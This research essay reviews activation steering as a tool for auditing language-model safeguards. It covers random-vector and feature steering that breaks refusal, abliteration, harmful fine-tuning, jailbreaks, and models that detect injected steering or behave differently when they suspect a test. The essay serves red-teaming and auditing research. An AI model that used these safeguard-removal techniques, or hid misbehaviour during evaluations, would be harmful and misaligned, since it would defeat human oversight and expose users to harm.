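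On average, steering in a random direction produced a harmful answer 4.6% of the time on Llama and 3.8% on Qwen. The paper reports a range of 1% to 13% across models and prompts. The post's range of 2% to 27% comes from an earlier version of the paper. People checked 100 answers that the judge model had flagged as harmful and disagreed with six, so few of these cases are false positives. The judge model counted incoherent text as safe.

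An auditor can use these rates as a baseline. If a carefully made vector raises Llama's harmful compliance rate from 0% to 5% at this strength, its effect is about the same as that of noise. The rates are less reassuring for a model's developer, because a customer with access to steering could weaken refusal by accident.

With random steering, Llama gave harmful answers to 13% of requests about fraud and deception but only 0.1% of those involving sexual content. A benchmark with many requests about fraud would therefore produce a higher rate from the same random steering, so auditors have to test random directions on the same requests as their own vector instead of relying on a rate from another study.

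Strength also made a large difference. In a separate experiment with a single harmful request, the researchers averaged the results of 1,000 random vectors at each of several strengths. The rate for Falcon3 7B peaked at 3% with a strength of 0.75 times the average activation size, then fell as the text became incoherent. Llama 3.1 8B reached 18% at 2 times the average size, well above the range in which its MMLU score held up. The 18% is therefore weak evidence of an effect on refusal in particular. It might show only that a badly disrupted model sometimes produces harmful text.

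### Random directions against features

When Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama with sparse autoencoder features, its average compliance rate on the full set of requests was 4.6%, the same as with random directions. The features are supposed to be more precise, so they might be expected to damage refusal less. But the researchers added the random directions at the middle layer and the features somewhat later, at layer 19, because the publicly available autoencoder was trained on that layer.

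The difference in layers limits the comparison in two ways. Random steering does less damage at late layers than at middle ones, so features that do the same damage from a later layer may be more harmful than random directions. The researchers also scaled each push to the average activation size at its own layer, so a multiple of 0.75 can mean a different absolute strength at each layer. In a comparison at the same layer and strength, features had rates 1 to 4 percentage points higher than random directions, but this test used only one harmful request and one model. The evidence suggests that features are no safer than random directions, but it is too limited to show that they are worse.

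Of the 1,000 features, 817 broke refusal on at least one request and 353 on at least five. (The text and the post both give 353, but a figure caption gives 668.) The most effective features had harmless labels, such as "modal auxiliary verbs expressing possibility".

These counts provide a test of whether the features simply add noise. If every feature were equally disruptive and requests failed independently, an average rate of 4.6% would mean that fewer than 1% of features broke none of the 100 requests (0.954¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.009). Differences in difficulty between requests would only lower that share. In fact, 18.3% of features broke none, while one broke 35. So the size of the push alone doesn't determine the damage, and its direction matters too. The counts don't show whether some features interfere with refusal in particular or just disrupt the model more than others.

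### How far a random push moves along the refusal direction

Perhaps random directions reduce refusal because they happen to point slightly against it. In d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 entries, so the typical cosine is 1/64, or about 0.016. A random push of c times the average activation size therefore moves the activation along the refusal direction by only about 0.016c times that size, and is equally likely to move it toward refusal or away from it.

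*Rogue scalpel* uses this geometry to argue that the refusal direction can't explain the results. The post puts the chance of a random direction being close to the refusal direction at less than 0.1%, yet 387 of 1,000 random directions broke refusal on at least five requests. This shows that the successful vectors don't resemble the refusal direction, but it doesn't rule out that they work by pushing against refusal. Half of all random vectors do so at least slightly, and a slight push may be enough for a request that the model barely refuses.

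At a multiple of 0.75, a random push typically moves activations along the refusal direction by about 1.2% of their average size. The significance of that movement depends on how far apart harmful and harmless requests are along this direction. If the gap were 20% of the average activation size, a typical random push would cover about 6% of it. That might change a model's response to a borderline request, but it could hardly make the model comply with one it firmly refuses.

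The measurements on features are better evidence. Korznikov and colleagues compared the 30 most harmful features with a refusal direction and found a mean cosine of 0.027. The feature that broke 35 requests had a cosine of 0.005, so steering with it at 0.75 times the average activation size moves activations along the refusal direction by about 0.4% of that size. Such a small movement is unlikely to have directly caused the 35 failures.

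But this rules out only a direct effect at the layer where the researchers added the feature. Some later layers may respond by writing less of the refusal component into the residual stream. An auditor can check for this by measuring that component at later layers with and without steering. If it drops sharply in the answers that turn harmful, the feature weakened refusal indirectly.

Random steering could also weaken refusal without opposing the refusal direction at any layer. Llama and most similar models rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer processes it. A random steering vector is nearly perpendicular to the original activation, so adding it makes the activation longer, and the rescaling then shrinks the original signal, including any refusal signal. If the vector is c times as long as the original activation, the original signal shrinks to about 1/√(1 + c²) of its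 former size.

| Push, as a multiple of activation size | Typical movement along the refusal direction | Original signal after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 89% |
| 0.75 | 1.2% | 80% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 45% |

At a multiple of 2, the later layers receive less than half of the original signal. This weakens whatever part of the signal represents refusal, along with everything else, such as the topic of the request and the grammar of the sentence. This general disruption may explain much of the damage at high strengths. It can't fully explain the results at 0.75, because it would affect all requests about equally whatever the steering direction, and the results differed too much between features for that.

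Korznikov and colleagues also found that a vector that breaks refusal on one kind of request is usually not much more likely than average to break it on another. If a single refusal direction explained all the results, a vector that broke refusal on a difficult request would also break it on the easier ones, but the researchers found only a faint tendency of this kind. Yet when they averaged random vectors that had each broken refusal on the same request, the averaged vector broke refusal on many of the other 99 requests. On Falcon3 7B, harmful compliance was 63.4% with the averaged vector and 5.7% with ordinary random ones. On Llama 3.1 70B it was 50.4%, about double the random rate, but on Qwen2.5 32B averaging made the vector less effective.

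Both results make sense if the successful vectors share a small component and each also has a much larger random one. Averaging would cancel the random components and leave the shared one. In a single vector, the shared component would be too small to decide the outcome on most requests, so success would look haphazard. A next step is to measure whether the averaged vectors point against the refusal direction, or against one of the several that other researchers have proposed.

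Li and colleagues blame overlap with refusal for the damage that their trait vectors did. The most harmful features in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment had almost no such overlap, so something else must have made them harmful. The two findings are compatible if steering can cause harm in more than one way.

### Side effects that appear only under attack

Researchers who propose steering methods usually check specificity narrowly. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Eight included some measure of fluency or general performance. Only two tested, even partly, behaviour closely related to what the steering was meant to change, and none tested whether that behaviour survived an attack.

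Goyal and Daumé therefore divide specificity into three parts. Take a vector meant to stop a model refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its scores on MMLU and GSM8K. Control specificity means that it still refuses requests that really are harmful. Robust specificity means that it still refuses them when they come with a jailbreak. For each part they report the change

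Δ = m(steered model) − m(original model)

where m is a measure such as accuracy. They read a large negative Δ as damage, which works for accuracy. For measures where higher is worse, such as the harmful compliance rate or perplexity (how surprising a piece of text is to a language model), an auditor has to reverse the sign.

One study tested five ways of making a steering vector on chat models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods included difference in means, the weights of a linear probe, and vectors trained directly to make the desired answers more likely. All five reduced unnecessary refusals while largely preserving general ability and the refusal of plain harmful requests. The steering was therefore precise by the usual checks, but it consistently made the models easier to jailbreak.

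This happened even when the researchers tried to protect refusal. One of the five methods estimates a direction for unnecessary refusal and another for justified refusal, removes from the first whatever it shares with the second, and ablates only what remains. For the other methods, the researchers made versions that also took justified refusals into account. The protection worked on plain requests but failed under jailbreaks. The results were similar in their second case, steering a model to trust information in its prompt over what it learned in training. The models still answered correctly when the prompt contained no such information, but irrelevant or misleading text in the prompt led them to wrong answers more often.

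Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern on Qwen 14B, where adding a simple attack to the self-awareness steering raised harmful compliance from 42% to 80%. But Li and Kasneci's cleaned vectors held up under automated attacks. The results may differ because the teams steered different behaviors. Steering power-seeking doesn't require changing refusal, so removing the overlap has little downside. A vector meant to reduce refusals is probably much harder to separate from the refusals that the developer wants to keep.

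Goyal and Daumé designed their framework for steering that a developer intends to use, where any loss of safety is an unwanted side effect. In an audit, the loss of a safety behaviour may be what the auditor is testing for. Suppose the auditor wants to suppress evaluation awareness. The intended change is in the model's belief about its situation, and the related behaviours that should stay the same include refusal, honesty and careful reading. Goyal and Daumé's results suggest that checking these only in easy conditions isn't enough. An alignment scenario puts the model under pressure, with a conflict of goals and a tempting way to resolve it. A vector that leaves refusal intact on plain requests could still weaken it under that pressure, and the auditor would mistake this for a change in belief. The auditor should therefore test refusal under comparable pressure, in a scenario where the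 model ought to do the same thing whether or not it believes the situation is real.

### Whether a model notices the steering

All of these controls assume that a steered model responds only to the content of the vector, but it might also detect interference with its activations. The Decoder's *According to Anthropic, language models can perceive some of their own internal states* describes an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude that researchers could inject thoughts into its network and asked it to report anything unusual. Anthropic then either added a concept's activation pattern or added nothing. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly identified about 20% of 50 concepts. If the injection was too strong, the concept took over the model's answer.

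A model may take an intervention as a sign of a test, so steering meant to lower evaluation awareness could raise it. The model would then behave well, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that its good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising tests. Random vectors don't solve this problem unless the model is as likely to notice them as it is to notice the auditor's vector. If it notices a random vector but not the "deployment" vector, the two runs differ in whether the model detected the steering as well as in what the vectors represent.

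Researchers disagree about how often models really notice steering. A steered model may say yes to a question about injected thoughts because steering makes it more likely to say yes to anything. *Mechanisms of introspective awareness*, which studies Gemma 3 27B, therefore counts a model as aware only if it reports an injection more often when there is one than when there isn't. This rules out a model that always says yes, but not one that steering makes more likely to say yes to any question. *Introspection or entropy?* also checks whether the injection produces more yes answers to unrelated factual questions. It concludes that current open models don't meet its criteria for introspection.

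*Latent Introspection* (2026) reaches a more positive conclusion about a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers injected a concept earlier in the conversation and asked about it later. The model's answers to unrelated control questions shifted less than its answers to the question about injection, so a general tendency to say yes explains only part of the effect. Its responses also carried up to 1.36 bits of information about which of nine concepts it had received, 43% of the maximum. This result is harder to interpret because a model can reveal an injected concept without noticing it. For instance, after researchers injected "ocean", Claude denied sensing anything but described oceans as calm in the same answer.

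Asking the model is also an unreliable way to find out. In *Latent Introspection*, the Qwen model denied in its written answers that anything had happened. But the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into the next-word probabilities the model would produce if it stopped there, showed clear signs that the model had detected the injection. These signs faded in the last few layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection works, the model's sensitivity to an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%.

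The low figure is probably closer to what happens in an ordinary audit, because nobody tells the model to look for an intervention. That may change if developers train models on documents that describe steering audits. Refusal may also be suppressing these reports. In one experiment, ablating refusal directions raised a model's detection rate for injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. An auditor who ablates refusal may therefore also make the model more likely to report the interference.

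An auditor can test whether a model notices steering without much extra work by asking separate copies of it whether they detect an injected thought. The auditor steers some copies with the vector being tested and some with the control vectors, and leaves the rest unsteered. The answers and the logit lens together give a rough measure of how noticeable each vector is, which the auditor can use to choose controls that are about as noticeable as the tested vector. The question shouldn't appear in the alignment scenario itself, because it's a fairly clear hint that the model is in an experiment.

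## Steering compared with prompt attacks and fine-tuning

All these controls take time that an auditor could spend on other attacks. Steering belongs in an audit only if it uncovers something that prompts and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) would miss. Most research so far compares prompts with fine-tuning, and many of the "activation attacks" it includes aren't steering in the usual sense.

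### What each attack changes

| | Prompt attack | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The input text | Activations, while the model runs | The weights |
| Access needed | A chat window or API | The running model's internals | The weights, or a service that trains the model on a customer's data |
| How long it lasts | One conversation | Until someone switches it off | Permanently, in that copy |
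| Removal claim | Shows a way round the safeguard without removing it | Proves the claim if it works | Proves the claim if it works |
| Margin claim | Tests it directly, for the prompts tried | Needs a demonstrated link with prompts | Gives a cautious upper estimate in some models |
| Dependence claim | Can change the clues in a scenario | Can target the belief itself, with controls | Changes too much at once |

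Some closed models can also be fine-tuned, because the companies that make them offer it as a service. Che and colleagues mention earlier work in which fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to jailbreak OpenAI's closed model GPT-3.5.

Ablation falls between steering and fine-tuning, since anyone with a model's weights can build the ablation into them and share the altered model. Practitioners call this abliteration. It takes a few hundred prompts and a single GPU, according to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026).

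Che and colleagues compared how much computation attacks need by counting passes through the model. The prompt attack that needed the most took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes, in which the model processes text. PAIR took 1,920, and a prompt written by hand took none. Their activation attacks took 600 forward passes and 600 backward passes, which compute gradients. Fine-tuning took at most 16 of each by their count. Computing a difference in means from 256 prompts takes 256 forward passes and no backward passes, plus some tests to choose a layer. These counts are only a rough guide because one fine-tuning pass can process dozens of examples.

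Steering therefore takes much less compute than an automated search for prompts, but perhaps no less than a short fine-tuning run. It requires less preparation than fine-tuning because the auditor doesn't need harmful answers to train on and can change the steering strength without training the model again.

### Recovering knowledge from 65 models

The main evidence on how these attacks relate to each other comes from versions of Llama 3 8B that Che and colleagues trained to lose hazardous biology knowledge. They saved eight checkpoints for each of eight methods and added one model released by other researchers, for a total of 65 models.

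They then attacked every model in 11 ways. Five attacks changed the prompt: three automated searches for strings of tokens, a version of PAIR, and the handwritten prompt. The other six tampered with the model: two changed its activations, one deleted weights that seemed unimportant, and three fine-tuned it. Each attack had to work across many questions, so it couldn't succeed just by pushing the model towards one particular answer.

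The table gives scores on the multiple-choice biology test, where the original model scored 70% and guessing would give 25%.

| Method of removing knowledge | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting trains the model to send its activations on the topic in unrelated directions. The best prompt recovered only two points, so an auditor using only prompts would have thought the method almost perfect, but tampering recovered 40. ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge, was vulnerable to both kinds of attack. TAR, which trains the model against simulated fine-tuning, looks the most robust, but it badly damaged the model, reducing its score on a conversation test from 0.78 to 0.12 out of 1.

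Fine-tuning restored much of the knowledge within 16 steps, although Che and colleagues also list a few runs of 25 or 50 steps. Their conclusion doesn't depend on the longer runs, because a single step raised the score by over 25 points for six of the eight methods. That step used text from biology papers with nothing hazardous in them, so the model could hardly have learned the answers from it and must still have had the knowledge.

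### Do the attacks measure the same thing?

These tests give each model 11 numbers, one for how much each attack raised its score. If the attacks' effects were unrelated and varied equally, three combinations of those numbers would explain about 27% of the variation between models (3 out of 11). Che and colleagues found three combinations that explain 89%, so an auditor who ran all 11 attacks would repeat a lot of work. The largest of these combinations separates fine-tuning on biology papers from everything else, which suggests that it measures something prompts don't.

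The 89% figure may make the attacks look more alike than they are. As described, the analysis doesn't put the attacks on a common scale, so an attack that moves scores by 40 points affects the result far more than one that moves them by two. Anything distinctive about a weak attack could be in the remaining 11%.

The margin claim depends on whether tampering predicts the success of new prompts. Che and colleagues used their five prompt attacks as stand-ins for new ones, since nobody had trained the models to resist them. Models that were more vulnerable to the activation attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to the prompt attacks. The same was true of deleting weights and of fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning on biology papers gave a cautious upper estimate of how well prompt attacks would work. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two such fine-tuning attacks did at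 least as well as the best prompt attack.

The study also included an attack from the UK AI Security Institute that the authors outside the institute couldn't see. Fine-tuning still matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. But the correlations with this attack were weaker, and clear only for deleting weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text. This counts against the margin claim, because the activation attacks, the closest thing in the study to steering, correlated only weakly with the attack that best represents an unknown prompt.

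The upper estimate can be too high to be useful. For representation rerouting, it is 66%, while the best prompt reached 28%. A developer of a closed model could reasonably reply that no customer has come close to 66%.

Che and colleagues also tried to predict each model's worst result under prompt attacks from its results under a few other attacks. The correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four predictors could include tampering attacks. Including them didn't consistently help to predict the average result under prompt attacks. Tampering therefore adds a little information about the worst case, which auditors care about most.

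The 65 models come from only nine training runs. Eight checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the sample is less informative than 65 independent models would be.

The researchers repeated the comparison with refusal, the usual target of steering. They tested nine existing versions of Llama 3 8B, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on every model except the compliant one. The success of tampering did not clearly correlate with the success of these prompt attacks, but with nine models a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be distinguishable from chance. Tampering did correlate with Cascade, a stronger multi-turn attack by the company Haize Labs.

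### How the activation attacks differ from steering

The activation attacks in this study start from the result that the attacker wants. The researchers took 64 biology questions and repeatedly adjusted a perturbation δ to make the correct answers more likely. In outline, they looked for the δ that maximises

average of log P(correct answer | activations + δ), with |δ| ≤ ε

where ε limits the size of the perturbation. They added it to the tokens of a fixed sentence that introduces the questions. One attack did this where tokens first become numbers and the other at an early layer.

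By contrast, a researcher who computes a difference in means may test a few dozen candidate vectors and keep the best, but doesn't adjust the vector to produce a particular answer. Steering also commonly acts on every token, including the ones the model writes.

Because the optimised attack searches among far more directions, a model that withstands it has passed a harder test than a model that withstands one steering vector. But the perturbation it finds has no identifiable meaning and can restore the answer through any mechanism, so it can't show whether the model's behaviour depended on a particular belief. The attack also recovers knowledge on multiple-choice questions, whereas a refusal vector changes what the model will write.

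The study therefore supports the fairly general claim that attacks on activations and attacks on prompts have something in common. It doesn't show that a model that resists a refusal vector will also resist jailbreaks. The objection that no prompt may ever produce the altered state applies equally to optimised perturbations and steering vectors.

### Forty trials and a capability limit

Small changes in settings can decide whether a fine-tuning attack works, so a model may look robust because the attacker tried too little. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, dealt with this by searching for the best settings for each model. They tested 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, against nine attacks. For each model and each fine-tuning attack, an automated search ran 40 trials. The researchers kept the trial with the most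 harmful answers, provided it met this capability-loss limit:

(original score − attacked score) / original score ≤ 10%

The score is accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Qwen3-8B started at 59%, so an attacked version had to score at least 53%. Without the limit, the most harmful version scored 18%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing, so it would have been of little use to an attacker.

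The limit is imprecise because the researchers measured accuracy on 560 questions. For a model that scores 45%, the sampling error is about 4 points either way, nearly as large as the 4.5-point loss the limit allows. Running 40 trials also makes a lucky score more likely, so some of the selected versions may actually have lost more than 10% of their accuracy.

All 21 models failed, with worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74. These are average StrongREJECT scores, not the share of answers that were harmful. The most severe attack on 14 of the models was a kind of jailbreak-tuning, which means fine-tuning on harmful examples that have a jailbreak written into them. Its average score was 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning of all the weights. In a smaller experiment, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3 70B were just as vulnerable.

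The nine attacks that Hossain and colleagues ran are eight kinds of fine-tuning and one embedding attack. None is steering, although they write that the benchmark implements each type of attack listed in their survey, which mentions ablation of refusal directions. The embedding attack optimises a few made-up tokens and inserts them in the prompt. These tokens are lists of numbers that correspond to no word, so nobody could type them.

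The embedding attack did comparatively little harm to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but the researchers tried only one published group of settings instead of running 40 trials, because each run took seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning attack. A more thorough search might have done more damage. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning defeats refusal in open models, but an auditor can't use it to judge whether steering is any weaker.

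### Safeguards trained against one attack

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened. One was trained with ReFAT, which teaches a model to keep refusing while its refusal direction is ablated in simulation. Another had undergone latent adversarial training. Neither method helped much against fine-tuning. After the malicious fine-tuning attacks, the two models refused roughly 9% to 13% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the ordinary model.

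TAR did better, with 38%, and its worst-case harmfulness was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary model. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. The capability-loss limit excludes this loss because it is measured from the TAR model's own score before the attack.

An auditor who tested only ablation might therefore approve a model like ReFAT and miss how easily fine-tuning defeats it. Developers can train models to resist ablation. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) cites a method that trains models to give longer refusals, which spreads the refusal signal over many tokens. The method cut ablation's success rate from 70–80% to under 10%.

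Fine-tuning alone can mislead an auditor too. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, ran both attacks on several versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One version used TAR, and another used ART, the researchers' own method, which simulates ablation during training. These are the harmful compliance rates on a benchmark called BeaverTails:

| Version | After fine-tuning | After ablation |
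|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 76.6% | 99% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART together | 43% | 67% |

ART lowered the success rate of ablation by 34 points but didn't reduce that of fine-tuning. TAR lowered the success rate of fine-tuning by 26 points, but ablation still worked 83% of the time. An auditor who ran only fine-tuning would have thought that ART was useless and that TAR was much safer than it was. An attacker with the weights can choose either method, so the removal claim depends on the higher success rate in each row.

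These results are the best evidence that ablation can find a weakness that fine-tuning misses, but they aren't conclusive because ablation may have had more attempts than fine-tuning. In their main experiments, Kuo and colleagues made 96 ablated versions of the model and counted a request as a success if any version gave a harmful answer. If each version had an independent 2% chance of giving one, 86% of requests would count as successes.

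They checked this by using separate requests to choose one version in advance. For SEAM, a safeguard meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model, the success rate fell from 73% to 58%. It was 2% without any attack, so ablation clearly defeats SEAM. For TAR, it fell from 26% to 6%, barely above the 5% without an attack. On the same benchmark, the table shows ablation succeeding against TAR 83% of the time. Such a large difference within one paper makes the TAR result hard to rely on.

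### What steering adds to the other two

For an open model with ordinary refusal training, steering mostly duplicates fine-tuning, which has already been shown to remove refusals in many models. Steering also adds little when the safeguard is the model's lack of relevant knowledge.

But steering is redundant only if someone also runs a stronger test. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found no public sign that Meta or Alibaba had tried to remove the safeguards when testing their Llama and Qwen 2.5 models. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations of its models. A quick ablation test would have been a clear improvement in each case.

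Ablation makes sense as a first test because it's quick, and if it works, the auditor may not need to fine-tune. A failure is much less informative, particularly on recent models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* quotes the developer of a newer method, which optimises the weights directly instead of looking for a direction, calling ordinary ablation "woefully inadequate" for the latest generation. The developer has an obvious interest in the comparison, and the paper's full title gives "Not Uniformly" as the answer to its question.

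Ablation can also give a better estimate of what an attacker would gain. Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusal from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models by both methods. They estimated dangerous capability as

accuracy on hazardous topics × compliance with dangerous requests

A model with 80% accuracy and 5% compliance scores 0.04. If an attack raises compliance to 95% without changing accuracy, the score rises to 0.76. The researchers call the difference between the two scores the safety gap. The gap grew with model size because larger models are more accurate.

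Neither fine-tuning nor ablation changed multiple-choice accuracy much. But when a judge model rated the Llama models' answers to 100 harmless trivia questions, fine-tuning typically lowered the ratings by 10 to 30 points, while ablation hardly changed them. Auditors who test a fine-tuned model may therefore underestimate what an attacker could get, and the multiple-choice test wouldn't reveal the error. The drop in ratings was smaller in larger models, and a more careful fine-tuning run might avoid some of it.

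Varying steering strength can be useful when a full-strength attack defeats every model. Hossain and colleagues tested a defence called Booster on Qwen3-8B, using a weakened fine-tuning attack with fewer steps and mostly harmless data. Booster reduced the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, the defended model still scored at least 0.82. An auditor who ran only the full attack would have missed the improvement under the weaker one.

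A steering curve might detect the same kind of difference, and the auditor wouldn't have to train a new model for each point. But weakened fine-tuning is also a graded test, and it's closer to what an attacker would do. The evidence doesn't show that steering alone reveals anything new, though it may reveal more when combined with a weak attack. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, Kuo and colleagues reached 37% by supplying the opening of the answer, 59% by ablation and 89% with both.

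The case for steering over prompts and fine-tuning is strongest when the auditor wants to change a belief, such as the model's suspicion that it is being tested. A prompt can say that the situation is real, but the model may not believe it, and the statement may make it more suspicious. Fine-tuning may also change the model's willingness to misbehave. With steering, the auditor can keep the scenario the same, including the temptation in it, and try to change only the suspicion. This argument is based on how the methods work, since none of the comparisons above tests beliefs. The bookshelf vector also showed how easily steering can change behaviour for reasons other than a change in belief.

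No study seems to have compared prompts, steering vectors and fine-tuning on the same models with equal search effort. Dombrowski and colleagues come closest, but they used no prompt attacks or hardened models. Kuo and colleagues did use hardened models, but their only attack that didn't tamper with the model was a fixed opening for the answer. Che and colleagues used strong prompt attacks but no ordinary steering vectors.

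The missing study would include ordinary and hardened models and hold back some prompt attacks. Researchers would predict how well those attacks succeed from the results of the other prompts and of fine-tuning, then check whether adding the steering results improved the prediction. Even to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between the steering results and the success of the unseen attacks, they would need about 29 independently trained models. For beliefs, they would need models known to behave differently in tests and in real use, like the one that wrote type hints, and would compare how well steering and rewritten prompts reveal the difference. If steering didn't improve the predictions about jailbreaks but revealed that difference better than rewritten prompts did, auditors of closed models could stop steering refusal and spend the time on evaluation awareness.

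## Comparing steering results between models

To compare 29 models, researchers need a measure on which equal scores mean equally weak safeguards. Two models that start answering harmful requests at a steering strength of 2 may not have equally weak safeguards. That depends on what the 2 multiplies, where the auditor adds the vector, and how many other vectors the auditor tried first.

### Why raw strength doesn't carry over

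Suppose an auditor adds a vector of length 5 to two models. The average activation at the steered layer has length 10 in Model A and 100 in Model B, so the vector is 50% of that length in Model A but only 5% in Model B. If steering changes Model A's behavior but not Model B's, the vector may have been too small to have an effect in Model B.

Li and colleagues use raw mean differences, so the same steering multiple can be a stronger push in one model than in another, relative to the length of each model's activations. Korznikov and colleagues use multiples of the average activation length, so a multiple of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the average activation in every model.

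Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show that raw units can mislead. They steered five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, towards concepts such as Paris. The raw steering vector was between 12% and 27% as long as the activation, with no clear relation to model size. When they used raw units and a fixed layer and strength, and measured the probability of the first target word, larger models looked steadily easier to steer. They report that this trend disappeared when they corrected any one of these choices.

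Saying the trend with model size "disappeared" is a little strong for five models. With the raw units and fixed setting kept but Paris words measured against Tokyo words, the effect still rose by 0.22 per doubling of model size (95% interval −0.02 to 0.62), so there could easily be a moderate trend.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three small models with vectors taken from the weights of a linear classifier. Llama 3.2 3B needed strength settings less than a twentieth of those for Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B. Activation size alone could produce such a gap. If one model's activations are a fifth as long as another's, its classifier needs weights five times as long to give the same scores. The vector added during steering, which is the weights multiplied by the strength setting, must be a fifth as long to keep the same size relative to the activations.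 The strength setting must therefore be 25 times smaller.

### Four candidate scales

An auditor could reasonably scale the push by activation length or by the natural spread along the steering direction, which is the standard deviation of h·r over ordinary prompts. The two scales can rank the same models in opposite orders, as they do with these invented numbers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
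| Average activation length | 10 | 100 |
| A push of 5, as a share of that length | 50% | 5% |
| Natural spread along the refusal direction | 5 | 1 |
| A push of 5, in units of that spread | 1 | 5 |

If both models start complying at a push of 5, Model A looks ten times as robust as Model B on the length scale, but Model B looks five times as robust as Model A on the spread scale.

Average activation length is easy to measure and can be used to scale any steering vector, including random ones. But most of an activation's length may have nothing to do with refusal, and a few unusual tokens can distort the average. If 19 tokens have activations of length 50 and one has length 1,000, the average is 97.5, so a steering vector set to 50% of the average is nearly as long as a typical activation. Korznikov and colleagues also found that the most effective multiple of activation length varied by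 model and layer, so using the same multiple doesn't test each model at its weakest point.

Measuring steering strength against natural spread shows more directly how unusual the steered activation is along the chosen direction. But the spread depends on which prompts count as ordinary, and activations may vary a lot along a direction the model hardly uses. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) gives a reason for caution, because measures of how well a vector separates its two sets of examples didn't predict how well steering worked across 50 behaviours.

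Ablation has the same problem of scale. In the two-number example near the start, harmful requests averaged 7 along the refusal direction and harmless ones averaged 2. Ablation moves the harmful average down by 7, which is 140% of the gap between the two averages. In a model whose averages are 7 and −3, the same shift is only 70% of the gap.

A third option is to match how much steering changes the output on harmless text. For each token position, the auditor can compare the unsteered probabilities p with the steered probabilities q using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

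D = Σ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t))

where t runs over the possible next tokens. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), which describes current tuning of strength as ad hoc, works out in theory how strength reshapes these probabilities.

This scale holds the overall disturbance to ordinary text roughly fixed, but the same change in percentage points counts for more when the model was confident. With two possible tokens, lowering one token's probability from 90% to 80% gives D = 0.037, while lowering it from 50% to 40% gives 0.020. Models also split text into tokens differently, so the auditor should add up the divergence over a whole passage instead of averaging it per token.

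A bigger difficulty is that a good refusal vector may barely affect harmless text. If refusal is well separated from everything else in one model but overlaps with ordinary writing in another, an auditor who matches D will steer the first model much more strongly, and it will probably look weaker. That result is fair if the concern is an attacker with the weights, who could exploit the separation, but it is weak evidence of how well the model resists prompts.

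The remaining option is to compare models at equal capability loss. The auditor raises the steering strength in each model until it reaches the capability-loss limit, then compares harmful compliance. Applying such a limit can change the results a great deal. In the first version of their paper, Korznikov and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 7B with random directions at 1.5 times the average activation length and got harmful answers 10% of the time. In the later version, they used 0.5 times the average length, which kept MMLU scores nearly intact, and the rate was 3.8%. They also steered a different layer, so the lower strength may not explain the whole drop.

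The choice of capability test affects the comparison. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that steering Qwen2.5 7B beyond a certain strength reduced its fluency and instruction following. A multiple-choice test measures neither well. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared 23 methods on two models and measured side effects on language quality, task performance and safety. It found that activation steering didn't beat an ordinary prompt on the trade-off between the intended effect and the side effects. An auditor who compares models only at their peak effect will miss such side effects.

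Equal capability loss can also mislead because a model that tolerates noise well receives a larger push before it reaches the limit. It may then give more harmful answers than another model even if its refusal is no weaker. This hardly matters for the removal claim, which concerns only what an attacker can get, and for that claim equal capability loss is the best of the four scales.

None of them is good enough for the margin claim until someone shows that it predicts whether new prompts will succeed. For the dependence claim, an auditor could instead match the change in belief between the two models. If a separate measure of evaluation awareness falls by the same amount in both, the auditor can reasonably compare how much their misbehaviour rises.

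### Layers, tokens and directions

Even with a good scale of strength, the auditor still has to choose which layer to steer. Wu and colleagues first steered the Qwen3 models at two-thirds of their depth, with a steering vector as long as the activation. They then used some of the concepts to choose a layer and strength for each model, and tested those settings on the rest. The table gives the share of concepts that passed their tests for a specific effect.

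| Qwen3 size | Hand-picked setting | Setting chosen on other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50% | 71% |
| 1.7B | 88% | 100% |
| 4B | 25% | 79% |
| 8B | 50% | 79% |
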